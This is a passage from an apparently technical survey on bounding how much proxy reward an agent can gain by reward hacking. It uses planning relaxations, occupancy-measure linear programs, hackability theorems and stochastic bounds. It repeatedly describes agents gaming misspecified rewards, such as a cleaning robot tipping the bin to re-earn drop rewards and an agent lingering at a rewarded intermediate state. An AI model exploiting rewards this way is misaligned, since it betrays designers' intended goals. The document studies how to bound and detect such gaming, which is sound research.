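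Using the shortest relaxed plan would avoid this error, but Bylander showed that finding it is also intractable. One action can help with several goals, and it is hard to choose the smallest set of actions that covers them all. Bäckström, Jonsson and Ordyniak (2021), in *Cost-Optimal Planning, Delete Relaxation, Approximability, and Heuristics*, studied polynomial-time estimates that never exceed the length of the shortest relaxed plan. Unless P = NP, any such estimate is sometimes too low by a factor that grows faster than every power of the logarithm of the number of facts. A planner that underestimates how many steps each goal takes will count too many goals as achievable within the horizon, so the reward bound will be too high.

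Many planners, including Hoffmann's, use any relaxed plan they can find quickly. This guides a search well, but the plan's reward is not a sound upper bound, because a better relaxed plan may exist. A sound bound requires the reward of the best relaxed plan, or a number proved to be at least as high.

Even the best relaxed plan may reach goals that the real agent cannot. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2005), Hoffmann examined 30 standard planning domains and proved that in 24 of them, the goal is reachable in the real problem from every state where it is reachable in the relaxed one. In the other six, a bound can include reward for a goal that the agent has already made impossible.

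### Paying for events or for the final state

The form of the reward can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose the designers replace the reward for each drop with a reward of 1 for each piece in the bin after the last step. The exact maximum falls to 3, because tipping no longer helps. The relaxed bound also falls to 3. The robot can still drop the same piece 11 times in the relaxed problem, but the new reward counts that piece only once. With 1,000 steps, the relaxed bound is 999 for the reward per drop and still 3 for the final-state reward.

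In the real room, the repaired proxy from earlier (1 per drop, minus 1 per piece tipped out) gives every plan the same return as this final-state reward. But its relaxed bound is still 11, because the relaxed robot can drop the same piece repeatedly without tipping the bin.

| Proxy reward over 12 steps | Exact maximum | Reachable sets, maxima added up | Delete relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per drop | 5 | 11 | 11 |
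| 1 per drop, minus 1 per piece tipped out | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 per piece in the bin at the end | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Designers can therefore sometimes tighten a bound by writing the same reward in a different form. The reward has to depend on facts that the agent can be rewarded for only once. Storing the running score in the final state is not enough, because the relaxed robot can still raise the score at each of 11 steps.

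Bounds on final-state rewards can also be loose if the rewards count facts that cannot be true together. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each piece in the bin and 1 for each piece in the hand at the end. Each of the three pieces can be in only one of those places, so the robot can get at most 3. In the relaxed problem, a piece dropped in the bin also stays in the hand, so the bound is 6.

Penalties can make the bound unsound. Suppose the robot loses 1 for each piece on the floor at the end. It can clear the floor, so the true maximum is 0. But the relaxed robot can never make "piece 1 is on the floor" false, and the same holds for the other two pieces, so its best score is −3, which is below the true maximum. Hoffmann explains that the relaxation works only if having more true facts or higher numeric values never hurts. Rewriting the problem can restore this condition. Here we can add a fact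 for each of the three pieces, such as "piece 1 is off the floor", which becomes true when the robot picks up that piece. The reward is then −3 plus 1 for each piece off the floor, and the relaxed bound is 0, which equals the true maximum.

### The most reward within a budget

Oversubscription planning deals with final-state rewards directly. The planner has a fixed cost limit and looks for the highest-utility final state it can reach within that limit, whereas an ordinary planner has a fixed goal and minimises the cost of reaching it. If the utility is the proxy reward and every action costs 1, the cost limit is the horizon. Researchers in this field treat utility as something worth having, so using their methods to bound a flawed proxy is an inference from their work.

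Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, gives the example of a Mars rover that carries a drone with 20 units of battery charge. A photo of one site has a utility of 10, and a photo of another has a utility of 15. Launching and landing the drone use 5 units each, taking a photo uses 2, flying uses 1 per grid cell, and driving the rover uses none. The mission must end with the drone back on the rover. Photographing both sites would use 22 units, so the best plan is to photograph only the more valuable one, which uses 18 units and gives a utility of 15.

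Delete relaxation gives a bound of 25 for this mission, which is the utility of both photos, even if we count every unit of charge. In the relaxation, the drone still counts as being on the rover after it launches, so it never has to land. It also still counts as being everywhere it has been, so it never has to fly back. It can launch next to the first site, fly 1 cell to that site and 3 cells from the launch point to the other, and take both photos for 5 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 13 units.

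If the planner instead treats the charge as part of the relaxed state, the bound gets even looser, because the charge never runs down. The relaxed drone can then go anywhere on one unit of charge, as long as no single action needs more than that. *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search* (Domshlak and Mirkis, 2015) points out that the usual numerical versions of delete relaxation also fail to reduce a budget as it is used.

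*A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning* (Katz and Keyder, 2022) shows how much a heuristic can overestimate reward when it ignores the limit on cost. In its example, an agent starts at one end of a row of three places and earns 10 for visiting each of the other two. Each move costs 1. With a limit of 1, the agent can earn only 10, but a heuristic that ignores the limit gives a bound of 20. Katz and Keyder found that in many benchmark problems, an agent with no limit can obtain almost any reward, so the heuristic is no more useful than a search without guidance. They therefore estimate the minimum cost of each action, including the cost of making it possible, and discard any action whose estimate exceeds the limit. The estimate is never too high, so this does not remove any plan that fits within the limit.

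Katz and Keyder also turn the problem back into one of minimising cost, where a plan's cost is how far its utility falls below the highest conceivable utility. For the rover, the highest conceivable utility is 25 and the least it has to give up is 10, so the most it can obtain is 15. Any lower bound on what the agent must give up therefore gives an upper bound on what it can obtain, so planners can reuse the many existing cost heuristics.

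Another way to bound the reward is to split the problem into several small abstract models and add up their maxima. Domshlak and Mirkis show that this is sound only if the planner divides the utility and the budget among the models in compatible ways. In their example, if one model gets the whole budget and the other gets all the utility, neither can obtain any utility, so the sum is 0 even though the true maximum is 1.

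Exact methods avoid these errors but may not finish. Speck's method, symbolic search, is a form of the forward reachability described in the previous section. It computes the states that the agent can reach at each cost, up to the limit, and records the highest utility among them. It stores each set of states as a decision diagram, a graph for checking whether a state is in the set through a series of yes-or-no tests. A small diagram can represent exponentially many states, although some sets have no small diagram. On 1,667 benchmark tasks, Speck's method found the exact maximum for 1,271 at the tightest of four cost limits and for 802 at the loosest. Over all four limits, it solved 3,929 of 6,668 cases, while the best method that examined states one by one, a search without a heuristic, solved 3,524. Adding one of Katz and Keyder's heuristics to that search reduced the number to 3,485, perhaps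 because computing a bound for every state takes time.

For the rover, exact reachability gives the true maximum of 15, while delete relaxation gives a bound of 25. Exact reachability is tighter when it finishes, but it did not finish in more than 40% of Speck's cases. The relaxed planning graph always finishes in polynomial time, even with 10³¹ states, but its bound may be no better than the sum of all available rewards.

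The maximum can be easier to find when only some plans are considered. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, start from an existing plan and choose which of its actions to keep, in the same order, to get the most utility within a reduced budget. They prove that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete and solve the problem exactly with oversubscription planning or integer programming. NP-complete problems are thought to be easier than PSPACE-complete ones. The maximum they find applies only to shortened versions of the original plan, so it does not limit what a different plan could earn.

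### How much must the intended goal pay?

Designers can also use bounds to decide how much reward to give for the outcome they want. In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) examine when a planning agent is certain to reach a goal state within J steps. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict where each sequence of actions leads, and chooses the sequence with the highest return. The goal must be reachable within J steps, and some path through it must have a strictly higher return than every path that misses it, because the agent could resolve a tie by choosing a path that misses the goal. The goal's reward must therefore exceed a threshold for any guarantee to be possible.

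Suppose the cleaning robot still gets reward for each drop, but its room also has a button that ends the episode and gives a bonus G. The button works only if all three pieces are in the bin and the robot has never tipped the bin. The intended plan takes 7 steps and earns 3 + G. The best alternative exploits tipping and earns 5, so G must be more than 2 for the intended plan to earn more.

An and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient when no reward is negative:

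γᴶ · r(goal) > the return of every path that misses the goal.

This condition leaves out any other reward on the way to the goal, so without discounting, G must be more than 5. Designers do not need to know the exact maximum to use it. If they know only that no alternative can earn more than 11, they can set G to 12. A loose bound makes the bonus larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

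An and colleagues note that designers often choose an arbitrary large number for the goal reward, such as 9999. With discounting, this may be too small to meet the simpler condition. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step without going near the goal. The goal reward must then exceed about 173 for J = 100 and 2.3 million for J = 1,000. The required rewards also grow quickly with several goals ranked by preference. Without discounting, each goal's reward must be more than J times that of the next goal down, so if J = 10 and the lowest reward is 11, the next two must exceed 110 and 1,100.

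The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the environment is deterministic, the agent's model predicts every reward correctly, and the agent compares all possible paths. An agent that samples paths at random may miss the best one, however large the reward for reaching the goal is.

The agent must also count down to a fixed deadline, which keeps it from putting off the goal forever. An and colleagues describe an agent that takes the first action of its best plan and then plans again. Suppose it looks J = 10 steps ahead each time, the goal is one step away and gives a reward of 100, and waiting gives 1 per step. Without discounting, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and then go to the goal, for a total of 109. After one step, the agent looks ten steps ahead again, and the best plan is still to wait for nine steps first. It never reaches the goal, even though the goal gives 100 and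 ten steps of waiting give only 10.

An agent can reach the goal without behaving as intended on the way. If the robot's button checks only that all three pieces are in the bin, the robot can bin two pieces, tip them out, bin all three and press the button at step 12. This earns 5 + G, while the intended plan earns 3 + G. Raising G makes the robot more certain to press the button, but tipping the bin first still earns 2 extra points.

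## When does a bound on total proxy reward limit the unintended part?

Any upper bound on total proxy reward covers every policy, so it is also an upper bound on unintended proxy reward. It also limits the excess, meaning how much more hacking can earn than the best intended policy. If no policy can score above B, and designers know of one intended plan that scores v, the excess is at most B − v. For the cleaning robot, the exact maximum limits the excess to 2, and the relaxed bound of 11 limits it to 8.

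Neither number limits the harm. The plans already listed score 5 and leave three, two or no pieces in the bin. Another plan also scores 5 but leaves one piece. The robot bins three pieces, tips the bin, bins one, tips it again and bins one more, which takes exactly 12 steps. If the robot could also knock over vases as it worked, the harm could be much greater, but the bound would still be 5.

An observed score is not much more informative. A score above 3 means the robot must have tipped pieces out of the bin, but a robot that scores 3 may also have binned all three pieces and then tipped them back onto the floor. The true reward can't exceed the score, since every piece in the bin at the end got there by a drop, so a clean floor requires a score of at least 3.

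### Adding the intention to the calculation

A tighter limit on the unintended part has to use some information about what the designers want. One way to include it is through the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The proxy return is the sum of R̂(s, a)·x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the true return is the same sum with R in place of R̂. Designers can then ask for the highest proxy return of any policy whose true return is at most some level τ:

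maximise Σ R̂(s, a)·x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′)·T(s | s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ R(s, a)·x(s, a) ≤ τ,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. The first constraint encodes the dynamics, so the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The occupancy measure of every policy satisfies this constraint, even if the policy uses memory, so the answer is a sound bound. If the task has a step limit, the state must include the step number, and γ can be 1.

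This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are weighted sums, so standard software can solve it. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a similar program over expected visit counts, with constraints on the probabilities of reaching several sets of target states. Using such a program to bound unintended proxy reward is an inference from that work.

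For the robot, we can write the true reward as 1 for each drop and −1 for each piece tipped out, so that it adds up to the number of pieces in the bin at the end. The program then gives these maxima:

| True return at most | Reward per drop, 12 steps | Reward per drop, 11 steps | Repaired proxy, 11 or 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

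A robot that leaves all the rubbish on the floor can match the highest possible score with 12 steps, but falls just short with 11, because five drops and two tips take 12 steps. The repaired proxy, which subtracts 1 for each piece tipped out, equals the true reward, so a robot that does badly also gets a low score.

The 4.5 in the table comes from a random policy. With 11 steps, no single plan with a true return of 0 or 1 has a proxy return above 4. But a robot can toss a coin at the start to choose between a plan that has a proxy return of 5 and leaves two pieces in the bin, and one that has a proxy return of 4 and leaves none. Its average true return is then 1, and its average proxy return is 4.5. Randomness did not raise the overall maximum, but it can raise the maximum when the constraint is on an average. A designer who checked only deterministic policies would therefore get a bound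 that is too low.

The certificates described earlier also work for this program. Suppose that a bounded function W and a number λ ≥ 0 satisfy

W(s) ≥ R̂(s, a) − λR(s, a) + γW(s′)

for every transition, with γ below 1. Adding up the inequality along a path gives Ĵ(π) − λJ(π) ≤ W(s₀), where J(π) is the true return. Every policy with a true return of at most τ therefore has a proxy return of at most W(s₀) + λτ. If the proxy never exceeds the true reward by more than ε, we can set λ = 1 and W = ε/(1−γ) everywhere. A policy with a true return of τ then cannot earn more than τ + ε/(1−γ) in proxy reward.

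### What designers need to know

Designers can replace the true reward R in the constraint on true return with a cautious estimate, R_low, that never exceeds R. The bound is therefore usable when they don't know all of R. If they did, they could simply train the agent on it. Any policy with a true return of at most τ also has a return of at most τ under R_low, so the replacement excludes none of these policies and the bound remains sound. The less the designers know, the lower R_low must be and the looser the bound becomes. If they know only that true reward is never negative, they have to set R_low to 0 everywhere. Every policy then satisfies the constraint, and the program returns the bound on total proxy reward.

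Designers may find it easier to state a rule, such as "never tip the bin". They can add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has tipped the bin during the episode, and require the flag to be true at the end of at least a fraction p of episodes. The program then finds the highest proxy return of a robot that breaks the rule at least that often. Constraining the average number of tips would not be the same, because a robot that tips the bin twice in half of its episodes averages one tip per episode but breaks the rule in only half of them.

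The choice of p matters when breaking the rule lowers the proxy reward. In an episode of 6 steps, the intended plan still earns 3, but a robot that tips has time for only two drops. The maximum average proxy reward is 2 if the robot tips in every episode (p = 1) and 2.5 if it tips in half of them (p = 0.5). As p approaches 0, the maximum approaches 3, because the robot can follow the intended plan in almost every episode.

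Using a rule doesn't require a numerical true reward, but the resulting bound covers only violations of that rule. For example, a robot that waits for the whole episode obeys a rule against tipping the bin but leaves all three pieces on the floor.

### Recovering the user's expectations

People often leave out a rule because they don't know that the agent could break it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines reward misspecification in terms of this kind of mistake. Each of the user's expectations consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number, which together limit how often the agent should be in those states (their occupancy). "Never enter this state" means an occupancy of 0, and "visit this state" means an occupancy above 0. The user chooses a reward that would lead to the expected behaviour in the user's own model of the world. The reward is misspecified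 if an optimal policy in the agent's model, which may differ from the user's, breaks an expectation.

For example, a user who doesn't know that the robot can tip the bin would be right, under their own model, to expect rewarding each drop to produce a clean floor.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward can satisfy both models. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has confused the switches. Any reward that looks right to the user makes the agent press the wrong switch. Looking for a single true reward to put into the constraint on τ then makes little sense. The expectation "reach the safe state", however, applies in both models.

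The algorithm infers the user's expectations from the stated reward. It assumes that the user can predict optimal behaviour in their own model, that this model is known, and that every expectation is either to avoid a state or to visit one.

1. Find the best return in the user's model.
2. List the states that no optimal policy visits there. Every state the user wants to forbid is on this list, because otherwise the user would have expected the reward to lead to it.
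3. List the states that every optimal policy visits. Every state the user wants the agent to visit is on this list.
4. Search the agent's model for a policy that avoids the first list and visits the second. If there is none, ask the user about the states that cause the conflict, update the lists and search again.

Each step uses linear programs over occupancy measures. One published constraint, meant to make the agent visit a goal state, needs correcting. It requires the state's occupancy plus a non-negative slack variable to be at least 0, which is true of every policy. Replacing the 0 with a small positive number would enforce the visit.

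Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, from 3×3 to 12×12 cells, in which the user's model was slightly wrong. In the walkway problems, the user did not know about a moving walkway. On average, the algorithm needed 1.4 to 14.25 questions to the user per problem, depending on the type and size of the grid, and took 3 to 225 seconds. A modified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, took less than a second but violated 0.9 to 6 expectations on average. The modified version used the two lists in place of the method's inference step, so this was not a full test of inverse reward design. A third method, which also relies on questions to the user, solved no problem within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan report no violations for their own algorithm, but they base this on what they consider a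 guarantee, not on a measurement.

The lists depend on what the state records. If it records only which of the seven arrangements the rubbish is in, the intended plan for cleaning the floor passes through all seven states. The list of possibly forbidden states is therefore empty, and the algorithm would never generate a query about tipping. If the state also records whether the bin has ever been tipped, every state after a tip is on the list. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest extending the state in this way for expectations about the order of events.

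They look for a policy that meets the expectations and don't bound the proxy reward of policies that break them. But their expectations are linear constraints on occupancy, so designers could add them to the program above. The designers would maximise the proxy return once for each expectation, subject to breaking that expectation by some minimum amount, and take the largest result.

### Is a nearly correct reward enough?

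If designers could make the proxy almost equal to the true reward, they might not need to list violations at all. Suppose that R̂ and R differ by at most ε for every state and action. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most ε/(1−γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the one with the highest proxy return. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1−γ) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε/(1−γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε/(1−γ).

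The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest proxy return. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum possible return of 100.

The loss can be this large. Suppose the agent must choose between two loops that both have a proxy reward of 0.50 per step but have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. The agent has no reason to prefer the better loop, and choosing the worse one lowers the true reward by 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

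*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a version for tasks with H steps and no discount. If a new policy's proxy return is higher than an old policy's by m, the new policy's true return minus the old policy's is at least m − 2Hε. True return therefore improves if m exceeds 2Hε.

For the cleaning robot, these bounds are useless. The proxy and the true reward agree for waiting, picking up and dropping, but they can differ by 3 for a tip, so ε = 3. With 12 steps, the bound on the loss is 2 × 12 × 3 = 72, but the robot can lose at most 3. The bound is so loose because it includes the largest error at every step, for both policies.

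*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a forum post, shows that a weaker condition is enough to limit the agent's loss. The proxy must not greatly underestimate the true reward in states the best policy visits, or greatly overestimate it in states the proxy-optimal policy visits, but errors in other states don't affect the limit. The robot's proxy never underestimates the true reward, and it overestimates by 1 for each piece tipped out. A robot that bins three, tips, bins two and tips again has tipped out five pieces, so the limit on its loss falls from 72 to 5. According to the post, the comparison policy need not be optimal and could be a human's behaviour, on which people can check the reward directly. The agent would then do almost as well as the human or better.

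### Treating means as ends

A reward that looks nearly correct can still produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for an example with three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, which the agent can leave only with a small probability q at each step;
- a means, with a reward of −1, which the agent must pass through to reach the goal;
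- the goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The agent can also stay at the means for as long as it likes. Marklund and colleagues score policies by their average reward per step. The best policy always moves on and averages q(M−1)/(1+2q). With M = 100 and q = 0.01, that is about 0.97, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state.

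Now suppose the proxy also gives the means a reward of M/20, which is 5 here, because reaching it is a sign of progress. An agent that always moves on gets an average proxy reward of about 1.03, while one that stays at the means gets 5. The proxy-optimal agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Even a proxy reward of 5 at the means is higher than necessary, because any value above about 0.99 has the same effect. An error of 2 at one state is therefore enough, although true rewards range from −1 to 100.

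Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally as a mixture of reward and value. A state's value reflects the reward an optimal agent can expect from then on. In the example, the means has a value about 97 higher than the common state, even though its reward is −1. A proxy made of 97% reward and 3% value therefore gives the means about 1.9 more than the common state, which is enough to keep the agent at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, a large enough M and a small enough q lead to the worst possible average.

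This result is consistent with the 2ε bound, which for average rewards limits the loss per step to twice the largest error. In the version with a proxy reward of 5, the largest error is 6, so the loss is at most 12, and the actual loss is 1.97. The error is small compared with the reward at the goal but about six times as large as the best average the agent can achieve. If we rescale the true rewards to run from 0 to 1, the bound allows a loss of about 0.12, but the best policy earns only about 0.02. A loss of 2 on a scale of 100 is minor if the agent could have earned 90, but it is the entire reward if the agent could have earned only 2.

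Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this mistake: the agent cannot visit the high-reward states often, and it can easily revisit another state that has a high value but a below-average reward. Both conditions hold in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. One agent, trained on a reward learned from human feedback, stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward included credit for being about to succeed, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

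### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

The error bounds limit how much true reward an agent loses. A stricter requirement is that increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, one with the higher proxy return and the other with the higher true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot only decides which rooms to clean, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because cleaning one more of the rewarded rooms raises the true reward by 1 and leaving the kitchen dirty lowers it by at most 1. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward but less true reward than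 cleaning only the other two rooms.

Random policies make the first pair hackable too. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has a higher average proxy reward than one that cleans only the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but a lower average true reward (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A reward is trivial if every policy gets the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. If a policy set contains an open set, then every pair of non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent is hackable. An open set contains, along with each of its policies, every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so do the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only good or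 predictable policies therefore doesn't avoid the result.

The proof is short for policies with memory, which can make one random choice at the start and stick to it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every return in between. For any other policy, one mixture matches its proxy return and one matches its true return. If the two mixtures had different proportions, a mixture with proportions between theirs would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. The proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards put all policies in the same order.

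Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward, and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is necessary because the original claim fails for a set of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. If the first policy has the higher true return, a non-trivial proxy must either rank the two policies the same way, which makes it equivalent, or rank them the opposite way, which makes the pair hackable. The correction excludes only such special cases and does not affect the theorem about open sets. The paper also gives a new proof of that theorem, based on whether a small change in policy can raise one return while lowering the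 other.

Hackability doesn't measure how much true return is lost. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere is still hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but at γ = 0.99 a policy change that raises proxy return can lower true return by at most 2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true returns differ by more than some tolerance. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely.

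### Small errors and breakdowns

A common objection to theorems that assume small errors is that reward hacking seldom involves small errors. A proxy usually works for the behaviour its designers had in mind and fails completely outside it. The cleaning robot's proxy has no error until the robot tips the bin. In CoastRunners, hitting targets was a reasonable measure of progress until the boat found the lagoon. On this view, the problem is how the proxy generalises to unfamiliar behaviour, and a theorem that assumes the error is small everywhere excludes that problem.

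Optimisation can also push an agent out of the familiar range. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true utility depends on several features of the world and the proxy omits some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used for that feature could have raised the proxy instead.

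In Neth's example, the features x and y cannot be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which gives a true utility of about 4.25, while the highest possible is about 6.64. Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. From x = y = 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but from x = y = 2 it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth concludes that proxy optimisation eventually does harm if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state that minimises that feature is worse than the starting state. The harm is limited by how far the omitted features can fall, which the proxy does not measure.

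Similarity measures that rely on familiar behaviour miss this kind of failure. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising one instead of the other. The distance depends on a chosen distribution of states and actions, and rewards in states outside that distribution don't affect it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes a known correlation between proxy and true reward over a reference policy's behaviour, and finds the policy with the best worst-case true reward. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. If the reference policy is the honest robot, the correlation is 1, but the guarantee doesn't cover any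 policy that tips the bin.

One reply is to measure the difference between the proxy and the true reward over all states and actions, including unfamiliar ones. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each reward as a vector with one entry for each state-action pair and measures the angle between the two vectors. A proxy that matches the true reward only on familiar behaviour may be at a large angle to it, so the theory allows for breakdowns. However, it assumes that someone can estimate the angle, which requires knowing something about the true reward in states that nobody has seen.

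The angle can also be small when the reward at a single state is seriously wrong. Suppose there are a million state-action pairs, each with a reward of magnitude about 1. The list of rewards, treated as a vector, then has a length of about 1,000, and changing one entry by 1 turns it by at most about 0.06 degrees. If the agent can reach that state and stay there, as in the example of means and ends, this one entry can determine its whole return.

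The 2ε bound avoids this difficulty because it uses the largest error instead of an average. It needs to hold only for states the agent can reach, so designers have to check the proxy only in the over-approximated reachable sets described earlier. Where they cannot check it, the cautious estimate R_low has to be very low. For example, if nobody knows how much damage tipping does, even a tiny chance of it brings the estimated true return below τ. The constraint then excludes almost nothing, and the bound on unintended proxy reward returns to the overall maximum of 5.

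## How do random outcomes change the bound?

In a deterministic world, a plan earns the same return every time, so the most an agent can ever collect is also the most it can collect on average. When actions have random outcomes, a bound B on proxy reward can mean three different things:

- no possible run pays more than B, however lucky the agent is;
- no policy averages more than B;
- no policy earns more than B with a probability above some small number δ.

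Suppose an agent has ten steps and can attempt an exploit at each one. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and only the first success gives a reward, which is 100. The possible-path bound is 100 because an attempt could succeed. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the highest expected return is 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.56. The high-probability bound is 0 for δ = 0.1, because at least 90% of episodes give no reward under any policy. For δ = 0.05 it is 100, because the agent can succeed with probability 0.096, which exceeds 0.05.

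Suppose the agent can instead use any step for honest work, which gives a reward of 1. An attempt also gives 1 on average (0.01 × 100), so no policy can average a total reward above 10.

| Bound on the return | Exploit only | Exploit or honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Most on any possible path | 100 | 109 |
| Highest expected return | 9.56 | 10 |
| Level exceeded in at most 10% of episodes | 0 | 10 |
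| Level exceeded in at most 5% of episodes | 100 | 104 |

The agent earns 109 if its first attempt succeeds and it works for the other nine steps. To have more than a 5% chance of success, it must be ready to make six attempts. That leaves four steps for work, which gives the figure of 104.

### Which bound to use

An average can hide a rare, large exploit. Ten steps of honest work earn 10, the highest expected return, so a designer who compared only expected returns would find no loophole. But an agent that keeps trying the exploit succeeds in 9.6% of episodes, and over 100 episodes it succeeds at least once with probability 0.99996. If a single success does lasting damage, the designer needs the possible-path bound or the probability of success. The Q\*bert bug was also unreliable, so the median score of the network that could trigger it would not have revealed the very high scores it could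 produce.

Expected return is the right quantity for judging incentives because reinforcement learning usually trains agents to maximise it. In the example, the exploit and honest work tie, so even a small penalty on every attempt would make honest work better on average. This conclusion is sensitive to the chance of success. If it were 0.011 instead of 0.01, an attempt would yield an average reward of 1.1, more than honest work.

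To set an alarm, designers need to know how high an honest agent can score by luck. Suppose each step of honest work earns a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so that ten steps still average 10. An honest agent then scores above 10 in 38% of episodes and above 16 in 1.1%. It can never score above 20, the possible-path bound for honest work, so an alarm set at 20 never goes off by mistake. An alarm set at 16 catches smaller exploits but goes off by mistake in about one of every 93 honest episodes.

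When returns are never negative, a bound on the expected return also limits the probability of a high return. By Markov's inequality, if no policy averages more than B, no policy earns L or more with a probability above B/L. Here that limits the probability of earning 100 to 9.56%, which is the exact maximum. The inequality can also give a useless bound. For δ = 0.05, it shows only that the probability of earning 191 or more is at most 5%, although no policy can earn more than 100. A more precise method adds the running total to the state and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the total exceeds L, and 0 otherwise. The highest expected value of this new reward is the highest probability of exceeding L under any policy.

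### Computing the highest expected return

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the episode. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest expected return from state s with k steps left, so that V₀ = 0. Then

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)·Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where R̂(s, a) is the average immediate reward and the sum covers every next state s′. For the exploit without honest work or discounting, this becomes Vₖ = 1 + 0.99·Vₖ₋₁, because the agent needs its remaining attempts only if the current one fails. The values are 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on up to V₁₀ ≈ 9.56. If we replace the average over next states by a maximum, and count the reward of the best outcome, the same recursion gives the possible-path bound of 100.

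A linear program gives the same answer. It looks for the smallest W(s₀) such that

W(s) ≥ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)·W(s′)

for every state and action, with no negative values. Any W that meets these constraints is a certificate of the kind described earlier. In the example, setting W to the number of steps left is enough, because 1 + 0.99(k − 1) is never more than k. This proves a bound of 10 without any calculation of powers. With honest work added, the same W still passes the check, and its bound of 10 is then exact.

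Chatterjee and colleagues derive such certificates from a general theorem about fixed points. A fixed point is a list of values that the update on the right-hand side of the recursion leaves unchanged. For non-negative rewards, the highest expected return is the smallest fixed point, and any list of values that the update does not raise is an upper bound on it. The update can also have larger fixed points, which cause problems for iterative methods.

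### When is it safe to stop?

Linear programming takes polynomial time, but value iteration is usually faster in practice (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*). Value iteration starts with 0 for every state and applies the update repeatedly. With a fixed horizon H, it is exact after H rounds. Stopping after four rounds in the ten-step example gives the best return from four attempts, which is too low for ten.

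With no step limit and no discount, the values in value iteration may rise forever without reaching the true maximum. Programs commonly stop when a round changes the values by less than some tolerance. If the agent can attempt the exploit as often as it likes, it will eventually succeed, so its highest expected return is 100. Value iteration gives 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, and with a tolerance of 0.5 it stops after 70 rounds at about 50.5. The error is then 99 times as large as the last change.

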